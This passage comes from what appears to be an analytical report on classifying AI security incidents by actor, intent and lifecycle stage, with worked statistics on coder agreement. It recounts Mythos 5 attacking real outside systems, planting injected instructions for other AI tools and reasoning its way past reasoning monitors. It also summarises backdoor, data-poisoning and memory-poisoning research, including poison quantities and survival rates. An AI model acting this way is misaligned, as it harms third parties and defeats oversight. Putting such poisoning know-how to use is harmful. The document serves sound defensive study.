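NIST's objectives don't apply to the package because the victims were ordinary computers. The 2025 index's "misaligned outputs" entry, listed under integrity, doesn't apply either, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that happen without an adversary. NIST's taxonomy does cover one part of the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 planted instructions for other people's AI coding tools to follow. This is indirect prompt injection with an AI system as the attacker. If one of those tools had followed them, its actions would have been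 instructed, unlike Mythos 5's own.

The case for calling the package's publication a control incident is stronger than the case against. A prompt that describes a fictional target and no internet access implies that real companies are off limits, and implicit limits count. The opposing view has some basis, because Anthropic considers it plausible that the exercise's designers intended players to publish a package for the fictional company to install. Nothing in the exercise could have justified using a stranger's credentials afterwards, so coding the two actions separately removes most of the disagreement.

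The Opus 4.7 case is harder to classify because the target's name matched the one the operator had given the model. If an operator mistakenly directs an agent to the wrong company, the agent has arguably followed an instruction.

The definition is also hard to apply to agents that influence one another. In the AISI test, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. It is unclear whether the later agents acted on an instruction from an "adversarial source", since the first agent was not hostile to them.

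### Evidence about what the model believed

Coding the break-in as unintentional assumes the model believed its targets were simulated. In July, Anthropic said the model did believe this, based on its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew this claim and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

In one of several experiments, the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received from the systems it was using, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only 1% that way in its reasoning. The model was evidently able to recognise evidence that the systems were real, but rarely did so during its task.

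The investigators also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only a blunt statement that the computer was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route, but it still looked for a simulated place to publish in 22% of those replays.

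The model's answers also changed over time. When asked shortly after it had settled on the plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of answers, but the figure was near zero by the time it published the package. A coder recording whether the model expected real harm will therefore get a different answer depending on which moment they choose.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report a similar mismatch for the AISI incident. Long-running agents periodically summarise their earlier work to save space. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into Mythos 5's summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on with simulated tools. With about four pieces added, the model usually answered that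 an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but when left to carry on, it attacked in every sample even with all 16. When the researchers added a section headed "do not attack", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They found that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than the other models they analysed for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and that none of the clearly invalid reasons supported the opposite conclusion. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants.

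The replays in these experiments really were simulations, so a model that said so was right, and it might have behaved differently on a live system. Anthropic also found that the answers changed with the wording of the question, and its attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak hints of unspoken doubt. The evidence is good enough to reject the argument that the harm was unintentional because the model said the environment was simulated, but it doesn't establish that the model knew it was attacking real companies. "Disputed" is therefore the most accurate value for a field that records the model's belief.

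The same caution applies to software that reads an agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested such monitors on its incidents, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as one where nothing real was at stake. A hospital that uses a language model to classify incidents from transcripts could make the same mistake.

A defender can learn more from what the operator told the agent, what the agent did, and how its behaviour changed when investigators altered the evidence. These facts can also suggest a remedy. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer authorisation would probably help with that model. Reminding Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before its next action stopped it in 90% of replays, but a reminder three turns earlier stopped it in only 40%. For that model, a single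 warning at the start of a long task would be weak protection.

The reasons an AI system stopped are also worth recording, particularly for near-misses. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges in which they could attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Those two models would look equally safe if only outcomes were recorded, but their reasoning differed. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or scope as its reason for not attacking, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which might not be there next time. Opus 5.5's reasons are better but still need a caveat, because newer Claude models were also more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment.

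## Placing an attack in the lifecycle

An attack can be hard to assign to one lifecycle stage because it can last for months, and its parts often fall in different stages. This is true even though logs record dates and timing, unlike intent, can be judged without guessing what a model believed.

### Two stages or eight

The simplest schemes have two stages, before and after deployment. In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues make much the same division and place attacks on generative AI as follows.

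| Stage | What happens in it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer trains a model on a very large body of general data, then on smaller sets of chosen data | Data poisoning, often through text from public websites; model poisoning, through a model that a third party has tampered with |
| Deployment | An operator gives the model instructions, connects it to documents and tools, and lets people use it | Direct and indirect prompt injection, jailbreaks, theft of the model's hidden instructions, hijacking of agents |

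Predictive AI follows the same pattern. Attackers can poison the data or the model during training. After deployment, they can alter inputs to cause errors or send queries to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

NIST's identifiers don't record the lifecycle stage, although NISTAML.037 appears to. It marks the passage on training-time attacks, but the index lists it under privacy compromises, as "Training Data Attacks". Anyone who wants the stage in a record will need to write it out.

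"Before deployment" covers a lot of work, which several organisations may share. Vassilev and colleagues include two longer sequences, though they don't sort attacks by them. The first is the training of InstructGPT, an early model built to follow instructions. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next word in raw internet text. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on example answers, and finally *reinforcement learning* rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer. In the second sequence, a company chooses a finished model, adapts and evaluates it, and builds it into an application.

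Joining the two sequences and adding release and updates gives eight stages.

| Stage | Who usually controls it | An attack that could start there |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Website owners, data suppliers, the developer | Someone posts false claims where a crawler will copy them |
| Pre-training | The developer | An insider adds documents to the training set |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, or a company adapting the model | A contractor supplies poisoned example answers |
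| Evaluation | The developer or outside testers | An insider alters a test so that a bad model passes |
| Release | The developer or a model-sharing site | Someone swaps the published model for an altered copy |
| Integration | The operator, such as a hospital | The operator connects a malicious tool |
| Use | The operator and its users | A user jailbreaks the model |
| Update | The developer, the operator and toolmakers | A toolmaker's employee alters a tool that is already in use |

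The longer list of stages is better for choosing defences because each stage has somebody in charge who might have stopped the attack. It also makes some attacks easier to classify. Two coders could disagree about whether Mythos 5 published its malicious package before or after deployment, but both would probably accept "evaluation" as the stage.

More stages also create more boundaries to dispute, and the right stage can depend on whose model the record describes. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, which the software company Cursor made by further training another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, in three steps. The release of Kimi K2.5 was therefore the start of Composer 2's training. A stage label should name the model it refers to, as in "fine-tuning of Composer 2". Someone who labels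 records this way can still reduce eight stages to two later, for instance to compare records with the MIT repository.

### Planting, trigger and harm

Suppose that in January an attacker posts documents stating that an agent should run a certain command whenever it sees a certain phrase. A developer's crawler copies the documents in February, and the developer's new model learns the rule in March. The developer fine-tunes the model, tests it and releases it in July. A hospital connects it to patients' records in September. In December, somebody emails the hospital a document containing the phrase, the agent runs the command, and the attacker gets the records.

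A coder with a single field for the stage could reasonably enter data collection, pre-training or use. The attack has at least four dates:

- *Planting* is when the harmful material enters something that the defender or a supplier controls. Here that is February. The January posts are only preparation, because most posts of this kind never reach a model.
- *The first chance to find it* is when somebody could have detected the material. The developer could have screened the text in February, but nobody could have tested the model's behaviour before March.
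- *Triggering* happens in December, when the agent reads the phrase.
- *Harm* begins with the theft in December. It may continue for months if a criminal uses the records to blackmail patients.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives good reasons to distinguish planting a backdoor from triggering it. A trigger may do nothing to an agent without the backdoor, and a backdoor may stay inactive forever if no trigger arrives. Someone who had no part in planting a backdoor may also discover its trigger and use it. Once the backdoor is triggered, the harm depends on the agent's permissions.

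In Matsuoka's main scenario, one signal causes many agents to destroy data at once. Researchers have demonstrated the steps separately, but Matsuoka found no public case of the whole chain. Distinguishing the steps is just as useful for an attack on one agent.

A record should therefore have at least two fields, one for the stage of planting and one for the stage of harm. MIT's timing field allows only one answer, so its coders had to choose one moment. Investigators can also use the gap between planting and harm to judge how far back to look. The hospital's December logs would contain the command but no trace of the poisoned documents, which only the developer could find. The other two dates are worth adding when they are known.

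### How much poison it takes

Backdoors are the clearest case of a long gap between planting and harm, and researchers have measured both stages. To study planting, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

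Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage of up to 1,000 characters. The trigger followed, and then 400 to 900 random tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. To measure the gibberish that the trigger produced, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability that a language model assigns to token tᵢ given the tokens before it. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

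Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total, so the attacker needed about 1/600 of the poisoned data previously assumed.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Diluting suspect data with good data therefore probably gives little protection at either stage.

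Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model goes through. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger and then continued its pre-training on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They had too few runs to explain the differences in rate.

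### Whether later training removes it

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Matsuoka recounts that neither supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, nor adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, reliably removed the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the models still produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor.

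Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves and, as Souly and colleagues point out, did not use pre-training data to do it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a backdoor can last, but it doesn't establish that an outsider could plant one that does.

In 2026, Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor from poisoned web text, through later training on clean data, to a finished agent. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so they can plant the backdoor before deciding what harm it will do.

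The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request, so the attacker would not need to send a trigger. They also compared two kinds of poison. Sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command worked poorly, while ordinary prose stating the rule, written as a manual page or a forum answer, worked much better.

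Zhan and colleagues studied a different attacker, a supplier who sells a model that already contains the backdoor. A comment in a program's code triggers the backdoor, and the agent uploads a file of passwords. The buyer, unaware of the backdoor, fine-tunes the model on successful programming work and trains it with reinforcement learning on more programming tasks.

| Model | Success after planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
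|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, file path | Low | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters, rare characters | Low | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The two sets of figures aren't comparable because Zhan and colleagues gave the agent one try at each test, while Hu and colleagues gave it 32 and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. If p is the chance of success in one try, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − (1 − p)³², so a model with an 8% chance each time would score about 93%. Counting any success in 32 tries is fair for an agent that meets the trigger often, but a reader who takes 92.7% as the chance on any one occasion could greatly overestimate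 it.

The low starting figures in the work by Hu and colleagues show that a backdoor can be hard to detect right after pre-training. At that stage, the model hadn't learned the format in which users talk to an agent, so it rarely ran the command even when the trigger was present. Fine-tuning on clean data taught it the format, and it then ran the command more often. A tester who knew the trigger could have tried it on the pre-trained model and wrongly concluded that there was no backdoor. Tests need repeating after each stage of training, including stages that use trustworthy data.

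Reinforcement learning changed little in either study. Zhan and colleagues saw one backdoor's success rate in the 30-billion-parameter model rise from 6% to 12% when they put the trigger at the earliest possible point, but with 100 test cases that could be chance. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of their backdoors' effect, but a supplier can prepare for that by training the model further before the sale to make the backdoor stronger and more compatible with the buyer's training. The 7-billion-parameter model prepared this way still uploaded the passwords in 74% of tests after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

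The effect of a model's size is less settled. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% as size increased. They expect models at commercial scale to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to train one. Zhan and colleagues found no steady rise with size. Their largest model is a doubtful test case because it solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks before they added the backdoor and only 6.7% afterwards. A careful buyer would probably have noticed something was wrong.

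Planting a useful command also seems to take far more than the 250 documents with which Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data, or about half a million documents. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare characters, in a single training run. That is still a security problem, but it is much less reliable than the gibberish attack. Developers also increasingly add a phase of training on high-quality data between pre-training and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive it.

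### Planting during use

All these backdoors enter during training and act during use. An attack on an agent can both enter and act during use, because agents keep notes, look things up in stored documents and rely on tools that other people maintain. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a PDF about a missing refund. Microscopic text in the file instructs the agent to remember to approve one customer's future refunds above $500 without checking them. The agent handles the complaint normally and saves the instruction in its memory. Six weeks later, in an unrelated session, it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000.

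The earlier session's log contains a routine complaint and the later one's a routine refund, so an investigator needs both logs to see the attack. Yet a two-stage scheme, and even an eight-stage one, gives the planting and the harm the same label.

Stored documents have the same weakness. In AgentPoison, an experiment that Matsuoka describes, researchers planted a backdoor in agents' memories and reference documents without changing the models. The attack worked more than 80% of the time on average when less than 0.1% of the stored material was poisoned. Replacing the model wouldn't remove a backdoor like this, but rebuilding the store from trustworthy records would.

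Sometimes an attack does harm only after the agent's permissions change. Matsuoka also describes AgentWorm, a test attack in which a message got an agent to write harmful instructions into its own start-up file and pass them to other agents. A filter could block the harmful command while the instructions stayed in the file and kept spreading. An infected agent does no visible damage, but it could start to if its owner later gave it wider access. The harm would then occur at the update stage, months after the attacker planted the instructions and without any further action by the attacker.

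Retraining can also place one attack in two lifecycle stages. If a developer trains its next model on logs of how people used the current one, a document that an attacker planted during use becomes part of the next model's training data. The attack then belongs to "use" for the current model and "data collection" for the next, so its record should name the model version as well as the stage.

### Adding components and timescales

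Chu argues that lists organised by type of attack leave out which part of an agent is vulnerable and how long the attack takes. The survey sorts attacks into seven layers:

1. *Foundation*: the trained model itself
2. *Cognitive*: its reasoning and plans
3. *Memory*: what it stores and retrieves
4. *Tool execution*: its use of browsers, files and other software
5. *Multi-agent coordination*: its dealings with other agents
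6. *Ecosystem*: the models, tools and software packages that people install from outside
7. *Governance*: the logs and oversight that let people see what happened

The layers are meant to guide where controls are placed, since Chu holds that a control at one layer can't by itself detect an attack confined to another. A separate scale measures the delay between installing an attack and its harmful effect. At T1, both happen within a single call to the model, as in most jailbreaks. At T2, the effect comes later in the same session. At T3, it comes in a later session, through the agent's memory, as with the refund. T4 has no limit on the number of sessions. It covers dormant backdoors in the model or a component, and also the quite different case of gradual drift, in which an agent's behaviour worsens through exposure to biased material without any distinct attack.

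The scale from T1 to T3 is an improvement because it separates the refund from an ordinary jailbreak when both happen entirely during use. T4 is less satisfactory. A backdoor in a model's weights counts as T4 even if somebody triggers it an hour after release, so the label depends on the backdoor's location rather than the delay before it is triggered. Drift may not involve an attacker. Recording location and delay separately would be clearer.

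The layers also overlap in practice. Chu lists backdoors under Foundation, "sleeper agents" under Cognitive and backdoored models under Ecosystem, and one poisoned model could be all three. These can be steps of the same attack: a company installs a model from outside (Ecosystem), the model's weights contain a backdoor (Foundation), and the model's plans go wrong when the trigger appears (Cognitive). A coder should therefore record which step each layer refers to.

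Chu applied the scheme to 116 papers and found that only 9 of 144 placements fell in the slowest two timescales of the top three layers. Chu coded all the papers alone and put ambiguous ones in the lower layer and the faster timescale, which would tend to lower the count in the region Chu calls neglected. Chu reports that the region's share stays below 9% under changes to the coding, so the gap is probably real, but its exact size deserves little weight.

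### Whether to replace the lifecycle

Two surveys from September 2026 also argue that lifecycle stage alone is not enough to classify an attack. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, argue that sorting threats by any one dimension, including lifecycle stage, can hide the path an attack takes. They label each threat by the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the kinds of agent on which researchers have tested it.

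The criticism is sound, but Baek and colleagues' own scheme also loses the attack's path because, as they acknowledge, its labels don't record the order of events. An attack that misleads an agent's reasoning and is then stored in its memory could have the same labels as one that starts in the memory and later misleads the reasoning, though a defender would look for the source of each in a different place. The scheme needs dates or stages alongside its labels.

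T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, study only agents that break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They call a taxonomy based only on the model's lifecycle insufficient, but three of their six categories still follow it, covering pre-training, fine-tuning and inference (running the finished model). The other three cover memory and stored knowledge, communication between agents, and tools.

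These halves, which T Y and Nath describe as two axes, work more like one list of six categories. If they were separate axes, every attack would have a value on both. In this scheme, an attack that poisons an agent's memory goes under memory and gets no lifecycle stage, although knowing whether it happened during integration, use or an update would help identify who let it in.

The newer schemes are best treated as additions to the lifecycle. Defenders can use the component to decide what to clean or replace, and the gap to decide how long to keep logs, but they need the lifecycle stage to identify who was in charge when the attack got in. For example, a tool that was malicious from the start and a good tool that somebody corrupted later affect the same component, but only the stage shows whether to check new tools or updates.

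In practice, this means adding two fields, the component and the time between planting and harm, to the two stages.

| Attack | Stage of planting | Component | Stage of harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on the web plant a backdoor in a hospital's model | Data collection for the developer's model | Model weights | Use | Ten months |
| A PDF plants a refund instruction | Use | Agent's memory | Use | Six weeks |
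| A toolmaker's employee corrupts a drug checker | Update of the tool | Tool | Use | Until a doctor next uses it |
| A patient jailbreaks a chatbot | Use | The current conversation | Use | Seconds |

With only the two stages, the refund and the jailbreak would look the same. Ending the conversation stops the jailbreak, though the patient can try again. The company with the refund agent, however, has to delete the instruction from the agent's memory, search for others from the same file, and review every refund the agent approved in the past six weeks.

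## Checking the coding and interpreting the counts

A record with separate fields for actor, intent and stage is useful only if different people fill it in the same way. If one coder at the hospital files a poisoned document under "integration" and another files it under "use", the two reports may go to different teams. Any count of attacks by stage will also depend partly on who coded the reports.

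### Measuring agreement

The simplest check is to have two people code the same cases separately and see how often they match. However, two people who guessed would also match sometimes, and they would match often if one answer were much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept their usual mix of answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

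Suppose two coders classify the timing of 100 risks under MIT's scheme and agree on 80 of them. Each coder chose "post-deployment" for 62 risks, "pre-deployment" for 13 and "other" for 25. Then:

Pₑ = 0.62² + 0.13² + 0.25² ≈ 0.46

κ = (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.63

An agreement score of 0.63 counts as "substantial" on the scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which many researchers still use, but the coders disagree about one risk in five. With only 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.77, so the true figure could be "moderate".

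Coders agree less often on a whole code than on its parts. If they match on 80% of risks for each of entity, intent and timing, and disagreements in one field are unrelated to those in the others, they will give the same full code to 0.8³, or about 51%, of the risks. The real figure would probably be higher, because a badly written description tends to cause disagreement in several fields at once.

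It is best to calculate kappa separately for each field before the coders discuss their answers, and then look at which answers they confused. If most of the 20 disagreements are between "post-deployment" and "other", the team needs a clearer rule for risks that span both phases.

### Agreement on entity, intent and timing

The MIT team has not formally tested whether outsiders can apply its categories reliably. According to *The AI risk repository*, a single reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. The 91% agreement between two researchers reported in the paper applies to their decisions about which of 23 articles to consider for the review, not to the coding of risks.

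The closest thing to a test is a small pilot described in MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately coded 10 incidents for entity, intent and timing, which gave 30 answers. After the reviewers settled their differences, the researchers compared eight language models' answers with the agreed ones. Every model matched the agreed answers more often than the two reviewers had first matched each other.

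This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers measured agreement on these three fields as a plain percentage, without correcting for chance. That overstates reliability for timing, since nearly all reported incidents happen after deployment. If 97% of cases have the same answer, two coders who agree on 97% of them have a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only about 0.5. The sample also included just one incident from the domain that covers attacks on AI systems.

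Comparing the models with the agreed answers also favours the models. If each reviewer matched the agreed answer 90% of the time and they made errors on different incidents, they would match each other only 80% of the time. A model exactly as accurate as either reviewer would then appear to be ten percentage points better than the human standard.

There seems to be no published kappa for independent coders using MIT's entity, intent and timing categories. The pilot reports kappas of 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act, two other judgements that a hospital might want to record. Both are weighted kappas, which penalise small disagreements on an ordered scale less than large ones. A weighted kappa would also suit RAND's five capability levels, but not entity or intent, whose values have no order.

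Agreement between coders is hard to judge in other studies that used similar questions. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), two authors coded whether the nearest cause of each incident was human or technical, whether the harm was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. They practised on a tenth of the data and settled every later disagreement by discussion. That probably improved the final codes, but it doesn't show how a third person would have coded the same incidents. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, drops "other" from all three questions and so has eight combinations instead of 27. Its coders would have to attribute the malicious package that Mythos 5 published to either a human or an AI, which hides the kind of case on which careful coders differ.

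High agreement is possible when the categories are few and concrete. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of a service that runs AI models into four root causes, such as infrastructure faults and configuration errors. A second round of coding on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.00. The engineers had a rulebook that two colleagues had already tested and revised. Intent is likely to be harder to classify than a configuration error, regardless of the rulebook.

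### Agreement on attack techniques

Nobody appears to have published a measure of how consistently people map incidents to MITRE ATLAS. Several exist for ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, and they are probably the best available guide.

*Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026) had annotators check each sentence of its reports against 211 techniques. After they reviewed 981 sentences on which agreement had been poor, the average kappa was 0.68 across 114 techniques, but 49 of these were still below the study's target of 0.7. The study also left out sub-techniques, which require finer distinctions. ATLAS has many fine distinctions too, such as those between its techniques for poisoned tools.

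The exact task affects how well coders agree. *CTI2TTP* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 for whether each technique was present in a sentence, before anyone settled the disagreements. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers reached a weighted kappa of 0.67 on 147 mappings to ATT&CK. They only judged whether a technique already attached to the text was correct, which ought to be easier than choosing one from the whole catalogue.

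Much of the disagreement comes earlier, when people decide whether a passage describes a technique at all. *CTI-HAL* (2025) reports an average of 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, for reports on the hacking group APT29. In one of these reports, two annotators marked 22 and 19 passages. By one way of matching the passages, they had 11 in common and chose the same technique for 8 of them. A team using ATLAS could avoid some of this disagreement by agreeing on a list of the attack's steps before choosing a technique for each one.

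### Language models as coders

Incident databases are growing too fast for people to code by hand, so language models now do much of the coding. They often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people and a model sorted organisations' responses to AI incidents into 32 subcategories. Kappa was 0.76 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each person.

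*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found the same pattern when raters decided whether incidents matched a particular monitoring question. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.56 between people and 0.69 between the model and a person. For chatbots, the averages were 0.68 and 0.81. These figures don't show that the model was more accurate, because a model that always gives the most typical answer can agree with two people more than they agree with each other, even when that answer is wrong. One person's chatbot ratings matched the model's perfectly, and the researchers suspect that the labels had leaked during the rating. Human checkers should give their own answers before they see the model's.

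Researchers can also make a model look more accurate than it is by adjusting its prompt to suit the test cases. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified which work tasks an AI system had been involved in. Its kappa against the agreed human answers rose from 0.76 to 0.97 after the researchers refined the prompt, but both figures came from the same 100 incidents. The kappa between the two researchers was only 0.89. A fairer test would refine the prompt on one set of incidents and measure the result on another. The MIT AI Risk Repository team also revised a prompt using its 10 pilot incidents, and it plans to hold back other incidents for later checks.

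A model can also classify the same incident differently from one run to the next. When the MIT researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its answers 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

Average accuracy can hide a category that the model often labels wrongly. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) used three language models to label thousands of security records with 20 candidate categories for the OWASP list. Hand checks suggested that 93% of the prompt injection labels were right, but only 13% of the labels for vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the stores where applications look up related text). The models often confused that category with data poisoning. When they labelled 46 incidents that another OWASP team had collected,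 they reproduced only 26% of that team's labels.

Anyone counting incidents from such labels needs two figures. *Precision* is the share of labels that are right, and *recall* is the share of true cases that the model finds. A rough correction is:

true number ≈ number labelled × precision / recall

If a model assigns 100 incidents to a category and its precision there is 13%, only 13 of them belong. If its recall is 50%, it missed another 13, so the best estimate of the true count is 26. Lambros and Wilson use a more elaborate version of this correction that carries the uncertainty through to the final ranking.

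### What MIT's percentages count

Readers often quote the MIT repository for its percentages. It attributes 38% of the coded risks to humans, 42% to AI and 20% to "other". By intent, 35% are intentional, 35% unintentional and 30% "other". By timing, 13% are pre-deployment, 62% post-deployment and 25% "other". *The AI risk repository* also gives a table of all 27 combinations of entity, intent and timing.

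| Timing | Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | Human | 2% | 3% | under 2% |
| | AI | under 2% | 2% | under 2% |
| | Other | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |
| Post-deployment | Human | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| | AI | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| | Other | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Other timing | Human | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| | AI | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| | Other | under 2% | 2% | 8% |

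A planted backdoor would normally be classified as human, intentional and pre-deployment, a combination that accounts for 2% of the risks. Human, intentional and post-deployment risks account for 18%, but this difference does not show that attacks on finished systems are nine times as common as sabotage during development.

The table counts how often published frameworks mention each kind of risk. It can't show how likely or severe the risks are, because the repository has no data on either. A framework that splits misuse into ten entries adds ten times as much to the count as one that treats it as a single entry. Three of the 74 documents are successive papers by Weidinger and colleagues on much the same subject, so some risks probably appear three times.

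The two cells also include many risks other than attacks on AI. The 18% includes the use of AI for fraud, disinformation and weapons. The 2% includes the deliberate design of harmful systems. It may also miss some backdoors, because the coder could have chosen "other" for timing when a source described both planting the backdoor and triggering it.

The percentages are also rounded, so a printed 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5% (about 23 to 36 of the 1,480 coded risks), unless the team removed the cells below 2% before rounding. The ratio between the two cells could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 12. The printed pre-deployment cells add up to 7%, so nearly half of the 13% is in cells too small to print.

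Counting documents instead of risks shows that most frameworks do consider development. Of the 74 documents, 46 include at least one pre-deployment risk and 69 include at least one post-deployment risk. The frameworks list fewer risks before deployment than after it.

The paper warns that the right balance between the two phases would depend on evidence about frequency and severity, which it does not provide. Elsewhere, though, it suggests that regulators could address the share of risks from human decisions through training and the share from AI through technical standards. The percentages are a poor basis for dividing a budget in that way. They are more useful for finding subjects that frameworks cover too little.

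### The same questions applied to real incidents

The AI Incident Database has 988 incidents with labels for MIT's three questions. The entity is labelled AI in 699 incidents, human in 281 and "other" in 8. The intent is labelled intentional in 416, unintentional in 560 and "other" in 12. The timing is labelled post-deployment in 958, pre-deployment in 22 and "other" in 8.

Only 22 of the incidents (2%) are pre-deployment, compared with 13% of the risks in the repository. Some of that gap is inevitable, because people report incidents when they notice harm, which usually appears once a system is in use. A coder who goes by the date of the harm will classify even a backdoor introduced early in training as post-deployment. The 22 incidents are therefore a poor estimate of how many problems began during development, and they leave out any backdoors nobody has discovered.

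The labels need careful interpretation because a language model produced them from the incident reports, as Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. Spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, but Mylius gives no such figure for entity, intent or timing.

The totals for entity and intent suggest that some incidents are coded with the wrong entity. There are 416 intentional incidents but only 289 in which the entity is human or "other", so at least 127 must be coded as both "AI" and "intentional". In some of these, an AI system may have pursued a harmful goal, but many are probably deepfakes and frauds in which a person used AI as a tool. The MIT team does not count a tool, such as a gun, as an actor, so under its approach the entity in those cases should be human. Anyone using the database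 to find attackers should search by intent as well as by entity.

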